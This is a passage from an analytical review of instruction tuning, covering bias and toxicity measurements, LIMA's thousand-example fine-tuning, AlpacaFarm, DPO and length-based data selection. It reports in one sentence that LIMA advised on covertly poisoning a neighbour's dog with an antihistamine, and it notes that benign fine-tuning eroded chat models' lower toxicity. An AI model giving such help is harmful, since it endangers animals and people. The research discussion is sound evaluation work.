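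Two faults in the measure make this reading unreliable. The measure doesn't show which sentence the model prefers, so a model that gives 90 percent to the sentence with the female mechanic gets the same 0.47 as one that gives 90 percent to the sentence with the male mechanic. It also counts any kind of confidence as bias. If a model gives one sentence 60 percent and the other 40, the odds are 1.5 to 1 and the entropy is 0.97. If fine-tuning then makes the model more confident about everything and cubes those odds, to about 3.4 to 1, the preferred sentence's share rises to 77 percent and the entropy falls to 0.78, although the model has acquired no new stereotype.

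Sixteen epochs of training on short, definite answers could easily make a model more certain in this way. The two RLHF models' scores fit this explanation. The model that continued to train on pretraining text, where many continuations are equally good, has almost the same entropy as GPT-3 on both tests when there is no instruction. The other model has lower entropy.

Ouyang and colleagues found no clear pattern in the bias. They suggest that the instructed models were more certain of their choices, whether or not those choices were stereotyped. Their figures give no evidence that InstructGPT was less biased than GPT-3, but they also don't show that SFT made the model more sexist. Showing that would require knowing how often each model preferred the stereotyped sentence, which the researchers didn't report.

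### T0 and Flan-PaLM

BigScience, an open research project, built T0's training data from existing datasets and volunteer-written templates. In *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, Webson, Raffel and colleagues (2021) used this data to fine-tune an 11-billion-parameter version of Google's T5 model. They left out datasets built from forums and social media so that the model would not learn to write offensive text.

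Leaving out harmful examples did not remove the bias that T5 had learned in pretraining. T0++, a version trained on additional datasets, completed a sentence about a man's job with "Architect" and one about a woman's job with "Nanny".

WinoBias measures reliance on gender stereotypes using sentences that each contain two occupations and a pronoun. In half of the sentences, the correct answer for which occupation the pronoun refers to fits a stereotype, and in the other half it contradicts one. A model that relies on stereotypes will do better on the first half. On the harder sentences, where grammar alone doesn't settle the answer, T0 averaged 68.0 percent when the answer fit the stereotype and 61.9 percent when it did not. The gap was about 3 points on sentences that grammar does settle.

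A version trained on only one template per dataset had a gap of 13 points on the harder sentences, compared with 6 for T0. This is weak evidence that varied templates reduce bias, because most of the difference comes from T0's lower accuracy on the stereotyped half, where it scored 5.7 points below the one-template version. On the other half it scored only 1.4 points higher. A smaller T0 with 3 billion parameters had a 12-point gap but was more accurate than the large one on both halves, so a narrower gap is not always an improvement for the people the sentences describe.

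Webson and colleagues also used Winogender and CrowS-Pairs, but as tests of recognition. The Winogender task was to judge whether one sentence followed from another, and T0's median accuracy across several prompt wordings was 84.3 percent. The CrowS-Pairs task was to classify a sentence as stereotyped or not. T0's median accuracy there was 83.8 percent but its mean was 59.2 percent, so it must have done very badly with some wordings. A model can be good at recognizing stereotypes and still reproduce them, so these scores are not comparable with OpenAI's entropies.

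The researchers gave no bias scores for T5 before the tuning, so the figures for T0 measure its remaining bias but can't show whether instruction tuning raised or lowered it.

Flan-PaLM is Google's PaLM model, with up to 540 billion parameters, after instruction tuning on the Flan 2022 collection. *Scaling Instruction-Finetuned Language Models* (Chung, Hou and colleagues, 2022) reported that tuned models did better than untuned ones on tests of toxic language. The results were mixed for gender bias in translation and in working out whom a pronoun refers to. OpenAI's InstructGPT results, from a few months earlier, were also somewhat more encouraging for toxicity than for bias.

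### One dataset, two opposite effects on toxicity

Later chat models were clearly less toxic than their base models. In *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity*, Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) gave small open models from Google and Meta 2,400 prompts: 1,000 drawn at random from RealToxicityPrompts, 1,000 from its most toxic prompts, and 400 about race, gender, age and religion. They rated the outputs with a hate-speech classifier.

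The researchers also fine-tuned the developers' chat versions for one further epoch on Dolly, a set of 15,000 demonstrations from the software company Databricks. Dolly covers ordinary tasks such as summarising and answering questions, and its makers did not intend it to include toxic content. The researchers used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which needs less compute than full fine-tuning because it keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small number of added ones. The table shows the percentage of toxic outputs at each stage.

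| Model | Base | Developer's chat version | Chat version after Dolly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-7B | 9.2 | 6.3 | 5.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.8 | 4.1 | 7.3 |
| Gemma-2B | 5.0 | 1.1 | 8.8 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 6.6 | 0.6 | 6.0 |

The developers' tuning lowered toxicity in all four models, but it combined SFT with training on human preferences, so the reduction can't be attributed to demonstrations alone. Fine-tuning on the harmless-looking Dolly examples then undid most or all of the improvement in three models. Gemma-2B ended up more toxic than its base version. Llama-2-7B's toxicity rate hardly changed. Hawkins and colleagues give different sizes for that change in their text and table, but their statistical analysis found no credible difference.

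An earlier study suggests the opposite for the same dataset. In *Bring Your Own Data!*, Jain, Saifullah and colleagues (2023) added obscenities to the ends of Wikipedia sentences and checked whether models responded with profanity. The least profane model tested was Dolly-V2, which was made by applying SFT to the base model Pythia on the same 15,000 demonstrations.

The difference could be explained by the models the studies started from. Dolly's businesslike answers contain less offensive language than web text, so training a base model on them makes it politer. A chat model has already learned how to handle offensive prompts, and Dolly has no examples of this, so further training can weaken that behavior. This explanation is provisional because the two studies used different tests.

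Jain and colleagues found no average effect of instruction tuning on profanity across six pairs of models. Individual models differed, which the researchers attribute to the training data. MPT-Instruct was less profane than its base model, probably because its training included Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless conversations. WizardLM, trained on an uncensored collection of ChatGPT conversations, was more profane than a model trained on a filtered version of that collection. The average of zero therefore combines datasets with opposite effects. The study measured profanity with a list of swear words, which misses politely worded hatred, so its results cover a narrower kind of offence than those of Hawkins and colleagues.

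### Gender bias in 2025 and 2026

*Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025), from Apple, is the most direct recent comparison of base and tuned models. It uses WinoBias and a measure that, unlike entropy, shows the direction of the bias. Each of 40 occupations gets a score, which is the percentage of the time a model picks that occupation when the pronoun is male minus the percentage when it is female. If a model chooses "carpenter" 70 percent of the time for "he" and 30 percent for "she", carpenter's score is 40. The model's overall bias is the average of these scores, ignoring signs, and zero is ideal.

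| Model | Overall bias, base | Overall bias, tuned | Clear sentences, base | Clear sentences, tuned | Ambiguous sentences, base | Ambiguous sentences, tuned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral 7B | 40.9 | 34.1 | 29.6 | 22.4 | 52.3 | 45.7 |
| Falcon 40B | 30.9 | 29.5 | 23.9 | 19.2 | 38.0 | 39.7 |

Instruction tuning slightly reduced bias in both models. The pattern across occupations barely changed, with correlations of 0.99 for Mistral and 0.98 for Falcon between the scores before and after tuning. Correlations this high could occur even if every score had halved, so the averages are better evidence about the amount of bias.

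Sivakumar and colleagues think developers probably included some examples meant to reduce bias. Falcon's results suggest a simpler cause. Its bias fell on clear sentences, where grammar determines the answer, and rose slightly on ambiguous ones, while its accuracy on the clear sentences rose from 73 to 87 percent. A model that uses grammar more accurately relies less on stereotypes, but only when the sentence contains an answer. Mistral improved on both types, so its developers' data may have had a separate effect.

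Other tests give less stable results. *SPAGBias* (2026) tested how models associate places with men and women, and found that the base version of Llama 3 8B strongly linked every public space with men. After instruction tuning, the model linked some of these spaces with women instead, and neither version was close to neutral. One would not expect these reversals from the WinoBias correlations.

Larger models do better on some measures. *Investigating the Impact of Learner Errors on Social Bias* (2026) reports WinoBias scores of 20.0, 11.5 and 6.7 for Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, where higher means more biased. The researchers also inserted the kinds of mistakes that language learners make. At the highest level of errors in the text itself, the largest model's score rose from 6.7 to 12.2, so its low score depended partly on error-free English. Results also depend on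 the test. A Mistral model with 24 billion parameters scored as less biased than Llama 3.1 8B on WinoBias (16.0 against 29.2) but more biased on BBQ, a set of questions about short social scenes (23.5 against 17.3).

*Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) reports the same problem in the reward models used in RLHF. Six of 16 showed no measurable gender bias on Winogender, but three of those six preferred stereotyped sentences on StereoSet, another standard test. Adding an explicit instruction to the Winogender prompt changed 9 to 32 percent of individual decisions, so a good score on one test with one prompt is weak evidence that a model is unbiased.

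Gender bias also persists in the products that people use. *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous* (2026) tested ten models between May and July 2026, mostly through their ordinary apps. It used 17 pairs of phrases about topics such as toys, colours and sports, and looked at which gender the models inferred. None of the phrases revealed the writer's gender. Bias was common but varied widely among the models. All of them had gone through far more post-training than InstructGPT, and the study can't show which part of that training caused the differences.

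### Instruction-following and the content of the data

Some of these effects probably come from training models to follow instructions. One is InstructGPT's greater obedience, which made the model easier to control but no politer by default. Another may be that Falcon made fewer stereotyped mistakes on clear sentences. Lasting changes in how a model responds to abuse, or in which gender it assumes, seem to depend much more on the content of the training examples.

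Sivakumar and colleagues came close to isolating the effect of demonstrations' content. They put 100 solved pronoun questions into the prompt of Llama 3 8B, an instruction-tuned model, and varied the kind of answers while keeping the format the same. With no examples, the model's bias score was 27.8. Examples with stereotypical answers raised it to 30.6, and examples with answers that contradicted stereotypes lowered it to 20.6. A mixed set lowered it most, to 18.3. This set included ambiguous sentences with "Unknown" as the correct answer, which showed the model that it could decline to guess. But it also reduced accuracy on clear sentences from 95 to 83 percent. Unlike fine-tuning, these demonstrations did not change the model's weights.

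*Integrating gender inclusivity into large language models via instruction tuning* (Wróblewska and Żuk, 2025) shows how much a model can learn from demonstrations about gendered language. Polish speakers conventionally use masculine nouns for mixed groups and often for women, and models trained on Polish text do the same. Two annotators rewrote ordinary texts in inclusive Polish, and a third reviewed the results. They might, for instance, replace a masculine word for "lawyer" with a pair of masculine and feminine forms. The training set for this task has 23,532 examples, making it much larger than the PALMS dataset.

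The researchers compared the changes that a model made to a text with the annotators' changes and scored them using F1. This measure combines the share of the model's changes that were right with the share of the needed changes that it made, and a perfect score is 100. Bielik-11B, a Polish model that could already follow instructions, scored 0.5. Detailed guidelines in the prompt raised this only to about 3, and worked examples without the guidelines raised it to about 2. After SFT on the new dataset, the model scored 68.7 with no guidelines. Two other models rose from below 1 to about 60.

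The ability to follow instructions was plainly not enough here, even with the rules written out. Some of the gain must come from learning the annotators' conventions, since the test and training texts came from the same collection. The scores also measure inclusive wording, not stereotyping. A model could always write both the masculine and feminine forms of "lawyer" and still assume the lawyer is a man when a sentence doesn't specify the lawyer's gender.

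## LIMA: a thousand examples compared with RLHF

OpenAI's contractors preferred InstructGPT to a model trained only on demonstrations, but the typical demonstration had an answer only a sentence or two long. Longer, more carefully chosen answers might have worked better. In *LIMA*, Chunting Zhou, Pengfei Liu and colleagues, most of them at Meta AI, tested this by fine-tuning a large base model on 1,000 demonstrations. Training used no reward model or human comparisons. They then asked people to compare the resulting model, also called LIMA (for "Less Is More for Alignment"), with products that companies had trained far more elaborately.

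The researchers expected a small set to be enough because of their "superficial alignment hypothesis". Under this hypothesis, a model gains its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and alignment training mainly teaches it which format to answer in.

### Choosing a thousand demonstrations

| Source | Demonstrations | Average prompt (tokens) | Average response (tokens) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
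| Stack Exchange, science and technology | 200 | 117 | 523 |
| Stack Exchange, other subjects | 200 | 119 | 530 |
| wikiHow | 200 | 12 | 1,811 |
| Reddit stories | 150 | 34 | 274 |
| Natural Instructions | 50 | 236 | 92 |
| Written by the researchers | 200 | 40 | 334 |

The set has about 750,000 tokens. Stack Exchange is a network of question-and-answer sites, and its programming site is by far the most popular. To keep the large sites from dominating the sample, the researchers sampled sites at a temperature of 3. Under the usual definition, this means each site's chance of being chosen is proportional to the cube root of its size, so a site with 1,000 times as many questions as another is chosen only 10 times as often.

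From each site they took high-scoring questions that made sense from the title alone, and kept the top answer if it scored at least 10. A program then discarded answers that were shorter than 1,200 characters or longer than 4,096, used the first person, or referred to other answers. It also removed links and images but kept lists and code blocks. Solaiman and Dennison had also banned the first person from the PALMS answers.

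wikiHow publishes how-to articles that its moderators check closely. The researchers picked a category, then an article within it, and used the title as the prompt and the body as the response. Where an article opened with "This article", they changed the words to "The following answer". Reddit needed more care, because its users often vote for jokes over useful answers. The researchers chose 150 stories and poems by hand from a forum where people write fiction to a given premise. From Natural Instructions, a large collection of language tasks, they took one example each of 50 tasks such as summarising and paraphrasing.

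The LIMA researchers wrote the last 200 prompts and answers themselves. In one prompt, a nervous student is going to a first academic conference, and another asks for an email inviting friends to a book club. Many of the answers briefly acknowledge the question before answering it, a pattern the researchers kept to because early experiments suggested that a consistent format improved the model. They describe the whole set as 750 found examples and 250 written ones, but the 250 include the items from Natural Instructions, which they only lightly edited.

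The researchers curated LIMA's training data mostly by selecting existing examples, and much of that selection was automatic. Their own answers make up about a tenth of the response text. wikiHow supplied more than half of it before they cut off anything beyond 2,048 tokens, so LIMA learned to write largely from how-to articles.

### Training while the loss got worse

The base model was the largest version of Meta's LLaMA, with 65 billion parameters. The researchers trained it for 15 epochs in batches of 32, or about 470 updates, and gradually lowered the learning rate from 0.00001 to 0.000001. They added a new token to mark the end of each speaker's turn. They also used dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training and makes it harder for the model to memorise its examples.

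To watch for overfitting, *LIMA* tracks *perplexity* on 2,000 Stack Exchange examples held out of training. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, so a loss of 1.54 gives a perplexity of about 4.7, and lower is better. Perplexity rose as training continued, but so did ChatGPT's grades for the model's answers. Ouyang and colleagues had seen the same mismatch between loss and human ratings, and *LIMA* also reports it for smaller LLaMA models and other mixtures of data.

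Since perplexity was not a useful guide, the researchers chose a version of the model by hand from between the fifth and tenth epochs, using 50 spare prompts. The process therefore involved some human judgement of the model's outputs, though very little compared with OpenAI's rankings for 33,000 prompts.

### Who won depends on the ties

In the main test, each model gave one answer to each of 300 prompts. Crowd workers saw LIMA's answer and a rival's in random order, without knowing which was which. They were told to imagine that they had a super-intelligent assistant and needed help with the question. They could mark either answer as "significantly better" or choose neither. That wording probably produced more ties than a plain choice between two answers would have.

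The researchers compared LIMA with OpenAI's DaVinci003 and GPT-4, both trained with RLHF; Google's Bard; Anthropic's Claude, trained by reinforcement learning on feedback from an AI; and Alpaca 65B. They made Alpaca 65B themselves by fine-tuning the same LLaMA model that LIMA uses on Alpaca, a set of 52,000 demonstrations with answers written by an OpenAI model. They collected the five models' answers in April 2023.

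The first three columns of figures below are the crowd workers' choices, in percent. The last three are LIMA's win rates under three ways of counting ties.

| Rival | LIMA better | Tie | Rival better | Ties count as wins | Ties count as half | Ties dropped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alpaca 65B | 53 | 21 | 26 | 74 | 63.5 | 67 |
| DaVinci003 | 44 | 21 | 35 | 65 | 54.5 | 56 |
| Bard | 33 | 25 | 42 | 58 | 45.5 | 44 |
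| Claude | 24 | 22 | 54 | 46 | 35 | 31 |
| GPT-4 | 18 | 25 | 57 | 43 | 30.5 | 24 |

The paper's abstract reports that LIMA did at least as well as DaVinci003 in 65 percent of comparisons, Bard in 58 percent and GPT-4 in 43 percent. These figures are easy to misread because they include ties. Counting ties the same way, DaVinci003 did at least as well as LIMA in 56 percent of comparisons, Bard in 67 percent and GPT-4 in 82 percent. When ties count as half or are excluded, LIMA is a little ahead of DaVinci003, a little behind Bard and far behind GPT-4.

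LIMA's lead over DaVinci003 is also less certain than it looks. If each prompt was judged once, 44 percent against 35 percent is about 132 wins to 105. If the two models were equally good, a gap at least this wide would occur by chance 8 or 9 percent of the time. LIMA's deficit against Bard is about as uncertain. The results against Alpaca 65B, Claude and GPT-4 are much too lopsided to be due to chance.

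The researchers repeated the comparisons with GPT-4 as the judge, and the pattern was similar. GPT-4 favoured LIMA over DaVinci003 more strongly than people did, with LIMA winning 54 percent of comparisons, tying 23 percent and losing 23 percent. GPT-4 preferred LIMA's answer to its own on 19 percent of prompts.

To measure agreement between judges, the researchers gave one point when two judges made the same choice, half a point when only one of them chose a tie, and nothing when they picked opposite sides. Pairs of crowd workers scored 82 percent on 50 shared examples, pairs of researchers 78 percent, and crowd workers paired with GPT-4 78 percent. The half points make these figures higher than the rates of exact agreement. Two people choosing at random with the frequencies in the DaVinci003 row would score about 53 percent. The researchers had screened the crowd workers for agreement before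 the study, so a random group of readers would probably agree less.

Comparisons don't show whether an answer was any good, so the researchers also graded 50 of LIMA's answers themselves. They rated half of them excellent, 38 percent acceptable and 12 percent failures. For 43 of the 50 prompts, the training set had something in a related format, such as a request for advice or a letter. The researchers added 13 prompts to the other seven to test LIMA *out of distribution*, meaning on requests unlike its training examples. In one case, LIMA wrote a comic monologue about a Californian power company in the style of George Carlin. Nine of those 20 answers were excellent, seven passed and four failed. The sample is small, but it shows no collapse on unfamiliar requests.

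### Diversity, quality and quantity

To find out which features of the data mattered, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on different training sets. They used at least 2,000 examples each time, because training this smaller model on 1,000 was less stable. ChatGPT graded five answers to each test prompt for helpfulness, on a scale from 1 to 6.

| Training data (2,000 examples) | Average grade |
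| --- | --- |
| Stack Exchange, filtered | 3.83 |
| wikiHow | 3.49 |
| Stack Exchange, unfiltered | 3.33 |

The researchers attribute the gap between the top two rows to diversity, because every wikiHow prompt is a "how to" question while Stack Exchange prompts vary. They acknowledge that the two sites differ in other ways. For example, the average wikiHow response is more than three times as long as the average Stack Exchange response.

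LIMA cites the half-point gap between models trained on filtered and unfiltered Stack Exchange answers as evidence that data quality matters. But the filters also selected for style, by removing short answers and those written in the first person. The grading instructions given to ChatGPT also described a top-scoring answer as one that uses headings, bullet points or numbered lists. Some of the gap may therefore reflect layout and length more than the quality of the advice.

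To test quantity, the researchers trained models on 2,000, 4,000, 8,000, 16,000 and 32,000 filtered Stack Exchange examples. ChatGPT's grades for helpfulness did not improve, even with 16 times as many examples. This is good evidence that adding more examples of the same kind did not improve the answers in ways those grades could detect. It doesn't show that a broader set would stop helping at 1,000 examples, and helpfulness grades on everyday questions would not reflect gains in mathematics or programming.

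### Thirty conversations, six formats and thirteen refusals

The original demonstrations were all single exchanges. The researchers held 10 live conversations with LIMA and found it surprisingly coherent, but in six of them it failed to follow a request within three exchanges. They then wrote 10 conversations, edited 20 more from Stack Exchange comment threads, and trained the base model again on these 30 and the original 1,000 examples. The share of excellent replies rose from 45.2 to 76.1 percent, and failures fell from 15 in 42 replies to one in 46. The researchers found the new version significantly better in seven of the 10 conversations and no worse in the other three.

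An early version of LIMA often ignored requests for a particular structure. The researchers fixed this with an even smaller addition of six demonstrations, which are included in the final 1,000. One of the six is a product page with set headings. Before the change, when a user asked for a coffee shop's marketing plan with five specified headings, the model used its own headings instead. Afterwards it used the user's headings, though none of the six examples was a marketing plan. The researchers checked only a few such prompts, and the paper shows two of them.

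Both results fit the idea that demonstrations mainly bring out abilities the base model already has. Thirty conversations could hardly have taught LIMA to understand dialogue from scratch. The results also weaken the case for any particular set of 1,000 examples, because the original selection missed two ordinary things users want.

LIMA learned to refuse from only 13 demonstrations, in which the researchers partly or fully declined a request and explained why. The model responded safely to 80 percent of 30 sensitive test prompts, or 18 of the 20 without malicious intent and 6 of the 10 with it. Ten prompts are too few to estimate the rate for malicious requests precisely, since 6 out of 10 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 26 to 88 percent.

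LIMA did worst when the harm was implied. It refused to give out a celebrity's address, but when a user planned to slip something into the food of a neighbour's barking dog and asked what would "look natural", it recommended an antihistamine and explained how to give it. The researchers warn that LIMA is less robust than a commercial product, because an adversarial prompt or an unlucky sample can produce a weak answer. In the main study they took one answer from each model per prompt, so they could not measure that unreliability.

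### What the win over DaVinci003 leaves open

Zhou and colleagues conclude that pretraining matters far more than large-scale instruction tuning or reinforcement learning. Their evidence on instruction tuning is fairly direct, because LIMA and Alpaca 65B share a base model and differ in their fine-tuning data, but their evidence on reinforcement learning is weaker.

DaVinci003 was built on a different base model, one of OpenAI's own. If LLaMA 65B was the better base, LIMA could have won even if RLHF would have improved it further. A fair test would train one copy of the same base model on the 1,000 demonstrations and another with RLHF, then compare them. The researchers did not do this. Their trouble with 1,000 examples on the 7-billion-parameter model also suggests that the method depends on a strong base. *LIMO* (2025), which applies the "less is more" idea to mathematical reasoning, makes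 that dependence explicit by attributing its success with a small training set to the large amount of mathematics in newer models' pretraining data.

The test prompts may also have suited LIMA. The researchers wrote 230 of the 300, and the other 70 came from Reddit. One group wrote the training prompts and another wrote the test prompts, but the researchers acknowledge "significant contact" between the groups and shared assumptions that show in the data. A company's customers would have made different requests, closer to those DaVinci003 was trained on.

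Raters may also have rewarded LIMA's style. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) found that crowd workers preferred the longer of two answers 62 percent of the time and answers containing lists 69 percent of the time. These figures don't prove a bias, because longer answers can be better. But LIMA's data filters required long answers and preserved lists, and its human study had no separate check on whether the answers were true.

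### Demonstrations and reinforcement learning on the same base

*AlpacaFarm* includes the kind of comparison that *LIMA* lacks. Dubois and colleagues at Stanford first fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on 10,000 Alpaca demonstrations. Crowd workers then compared pairs of this model's answers to 10,000 further instructions, for about $3,000. The researchers used these comparisons in several ways, including reinforcement learning with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard RLHF algorithm.

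Crowd workers compared each model's answers with DaVinci003's on 805 instructions from five public test sets. They could mark one answer as only slightly better, but they had to pick one, so these win rates include no ties.

| Model | Win rate against DaVinci003 (%) |
| --- | --- |
| LLaMA 7B, no fine-tuning | 6.5 |
| SFT on 10,000 demonstrations | 44.3 |
| SFT on 52,000 demonstrations | 40.7 |
| 10,000 demonstrations, then SFT on the preferred answers | 37.9 |
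| 10,000 demonstrations, then SFT on answers the reward model scored highest | 45.7 |
| 10,000 demonstrations, then PPO | 55.1 |

SFT accounts for more than three quarters of the total improvement, and five times as many demonstrations brought no further gain. Both findings agree with *LIMA*, but PPO added almost 11 points to SFT's result, far more than the margin of error of about 1.7 points on each figure. The researchers did not compare the two models directly. If preferences follow the formula that reward models use, the figures imply that people would choose the PPO model's answer over the SFT model's about 61 percent of the time.

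The PPO model learned from 10,000 human comparisons that the first SFT model never saw. Its better result seems to have depended on how it learned from them as well as on having the extra data. When the researchers used the same comparisons for more SFT, by training on the answers that people had preferred, the model got no better (fourth row of the table). Further SFT on answers chosen by the reward model helped very little.

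But PPO's advantage was partly stylistic. The SFT model's answers averaged 278 characters, and PPO roughly doubled their length. When asked "Who made Berlin?", the SFT model credited the German people, while the PPO model wrote a paragraph of history that wrongly described Otto von Bismarck as mayor. Dubois and colleagues say they can't tell whether their methods improved the accuracy of the answers.

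The SFT model was also a weak stand-in for LIMA. Nobody had curated its demonstrations by hand, and it wrote answers far shorter than the 1,200-character minimum in LIMA's filter. It might have learned some of what it learned from PPO just as well from longer demonstrations.

Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025), in *Balancing the Budget*, compared the two kinds of data at equal size. They gave each model between 100 and 20,000 annotated examples and varied how many were demonstrations and how many were pairs of preferred and rejected answers. For the pairs they used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no reward model. Given a prompt *x*, a preferred response *y*₊ and a rejected response *y*₋, the DPO loss is

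$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(y_+\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_+\mid x)} - \log\frac{p_\theta(y_-\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_-\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

Here *p*₍ref₎ is the model before DPO, σ(*z*) is 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᶻ), and β sets how strongly the loss penalizes moving away from *p*₍ref₎. Training lowers the loss by making the preferred response more probable than the rejected one, relative to their probabilities under *p*₍ref₎.

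With fewer than 1,000 examples, using only demonstrations worked best. With more, mixtures of demonstrations and preference pairs did better, and the best share of preference pairs tended to grow with the budget. LIMA's 1,000 examples are almost exactly at the point where mixtures start to do better. On summarisation, helpfulness and school mathematics, 5,000 examples with 25% demonstrations did as well as 20,000 with 75%. These results support starting with demonstrations, but they give no reason to stop there if there is money for more examples.

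Raghavendra and colleagues also found that DPO did badly on mathematics when they applied it directly to a base model. The base model often gave answers without any working, and DPO did little to change that. When they spent a tenth of the budget on demonstrations first, the model learned to reason in steps, and DPO then worked much better. They tested models with up to 8 billion parameters and assumed that demonstrations and preference labels cost the same. When they had GPT-4o produce mathematics data, a demonstration cost about twice as much as a preference label, which would further favour spending on preferences.

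Two studies from 2026 found less benefit from adding DPO to SFT. In *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026), human assessors compared a baseline model with two others, one trained by SFT on curated demonstrations and one also trained by DPO on curated preference pairs. Assessors could declare a tie or fail both answers, and the percentages include those verdicts. The SFT model beat the baseline by 51.3 percent to 14.4, and the SFT-plus-DPO model beat it by 45.8 to 12.7. The SFT model won a larger share because it had fewer ties and joint failures, and when these are excluded both models have a win rate of 78 percent. In a direct comparison, the SFT-plus-DPO model did better than the SFT model, but the difference was not significant once the analysis accounted for several assessors judging the same answers.

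*AD4EDU* (2026) tested a narrower skill, describing the visual content of university lectures for people who can't see it. Two judge models compared the SFT version with its DPO successor. Excluding ties, the uncertainty range for the SFT version's win rate was 39 to 71 percent with one judge and 47 to 78 percent with the other. Both ranges include 50 percent, so the study found no sign that DPO helped, though it could have missed a modest effect in either direction.

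Reinforcement learning can also make better use of the demonstrations themselves. In *RLSR* (2025), the model wrote its own answers and received a reward based on the demonstrations, instead of learning to copy them word for word. On two datasets, this beat SFT with the same base model and data on 12 and 16 of 18 benchmarks for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, and on 13 and 9 for a Qwen model with 32 billion. The training datasets were larger than LIMA's and the comparison used benchmark scores, so these results don't show that people would notice a difference after training on 1,000 examples.

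Developers now mostly use both methods. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes SFT followed by reinforcement learning as common practice where a reliable reward model is available, and says this usually gives the best reported results.

### The thousand longest answers

If raters reward length, length alone may be a good enough rule for choosing demonstrations. In *Long Is More for Alignment*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) kept the 1,000 examples with the longest responses from Alpaca's 52,000. They did not check whether the responses were correct, and an earlier GPT-3.5-Turbo quality filter had given most of them a middling 3.5 out of 5. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of Llama-2-7B on this set and another on LIMA's 1,000 examples.

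Over five sets of test prompts, GPT-4 preferred the model trained on the longest answers in 46.3 percent of comparisons and the model trained on LIMA's data in 28.3 percent, and called the other 25.4 percent ties. Excluding ties, the model trained on the longest answers won 62 percent of comparisons, although selecting examples by length takes only a minute. A second judge model, Google's PaLM-2, gave almost the same result.

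Other tests showed a smaller difference or none. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers from 1 to 10, the two models scored 3.96 and 3.95. With the larger Llama-2-13B as the base, the longest answers no longer beat LIMA's data in GPT-4's comparisons. LIMA's data did better on multiple-choice tests of knowledge and reasoning, raising the base model's average from 53.1 to 55.9 percent, while the longest Alpaca answers raised it by about one point. Choosing the longest answers therefore roughly matched careful selection for chat but did worse on knowledge. The chat results still raise doubt about whether LIMA's researchers needed to put so much work into quality.

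Zhao and colleagues offer evidence that GPT-4 wasn't just favoring long answers. The model trained on the longest answers and the one trained on LIMA's data wrote answers of similar length, so length can't explain the win over LIMA's data. Both judges also still preferred the longest-answer model when models trained on the full Alpaca set, or on its highest-rated examples, were forced to write at least 150 tokens. When human raters were told to ignore length, the longest-answer model had a win rate of 71 percent against the one trained on all 52,000 examples. Raters could choose a tie, but Zhao and colleagues don't say how ties count in that figure. The human study did not include LIMA's data.

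Zhao and colleagues call this evidence conclusive. It makes it unlikely that a simple preference for longer answers is the whole explanation, but it can't rule out a preference for the organised, detailed style that long answers tend to have. People may share that preference.

They then had GPT-3.5-Turbo criticise and rewrite the 1,000 answers, and tested the models on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a judge model compares each model's answers to 805 prompts with GPT-4-Turbo's and cannot declare a tie. A model that matched GPT-4-Turbo would score 50. All the models below started from Llama-2-7B, and the last two learned from preferences as well as demonstrations.

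| Training | Demonstrations | Preference pairs | Win rate (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LIMA's data | 1,000 | none | 2.74 |
| Longest Alpaca answers | 1,000 | none | 3.16 |
| The same, rewritten | 1,000 | none | 6.00 |
| Rewritten, with noise added in training | 1,000 | none | 7.88 |
| Llama-2-Chat (RLHF) | 27,000 | 3 million | 4.96 |
| Tulu 2 (DPO) | 326,000 | 64,000 | 8.20 |

In the table, RLHF beats fine-tuning on LIMA's data by 2.2 points, or about 18 of the 805 prompts, when both start from the same base model. Both models score poorly, and the comparison may understate what 1,000 examples can do, because it uses a 7-billion-parameter base and Zhou and colleagues reported instability at that size. Even so, the result is evidence against the view that 1,000 well-chosen human answers make RLHF unnecessary.

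Training on the rewritten answers had the opposite result, taking Llama-2-7B slightly past Llama-2-Chat without any preference data. The difference between 6.00 and 4.96 is only about eight prompts, but the version with added noise is clearly ahead. Zhao and colleagues did not test safety, which was a large part of what Meta trained Llama-2-Chat for.

Their demonstrations also depended partly on RLHF. DaVinci003 generated the original Alpaca answers and GPT-3.5-Turbo revised them, and OpenAI had trained both models with human preferences. A developer who copies such answers saves the cost of collecting new comparisons but still benefits from the ones OpenAI paid for.

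## URIAL and later tests of whether fine-tuning teaches only style

According to the superficial alignment hypothesis in *LIMA*, a model's knowledge and capabilities come "almost entirely" from pretraining, and alignment shows it which of the many formats in its training text to adopt when it answers people. Zhou and colleagues inferred from this that a small set of examples should be enough to align a model.

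LIMA's success fits the hypothesis but doesn't establish it, because a thousand examples might also be enough if the tests reward style or if fine-tuning teaches efficiently. The hypothesis would be less plausible if fine-tuning changed the substance of answers as much as their wording, or if scores on tasks with right and wrong answers kept rising long after a model had learned the format. Interpreting such results depends on what counts as format. Bullet points clearly do and the boiling point of water clearly doesn't, but working through a problem in steps or declining a request could be either format or substance.

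### Where a tuned model departs from its base

In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) examined the effect of alignment training token by token. They had a tuned model answer a question, always choosing its most probable token. At each position, they gave the base model the same question and the answer so far, and checked how highly it ranked the tuned model's next token.

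Across 1,000 questions, the chat version of Llama-2-7B chose the base model's top-ranked token at 77.7 percent of positions and one of its top three at 92.2 percent. Lin and colleagues call the remaining 7.8 percent of positions "shifted". The share of shifted positions was similarly low for Vicuna and Mistral-7B-Instruct, which were trained by SFT without RLHF.

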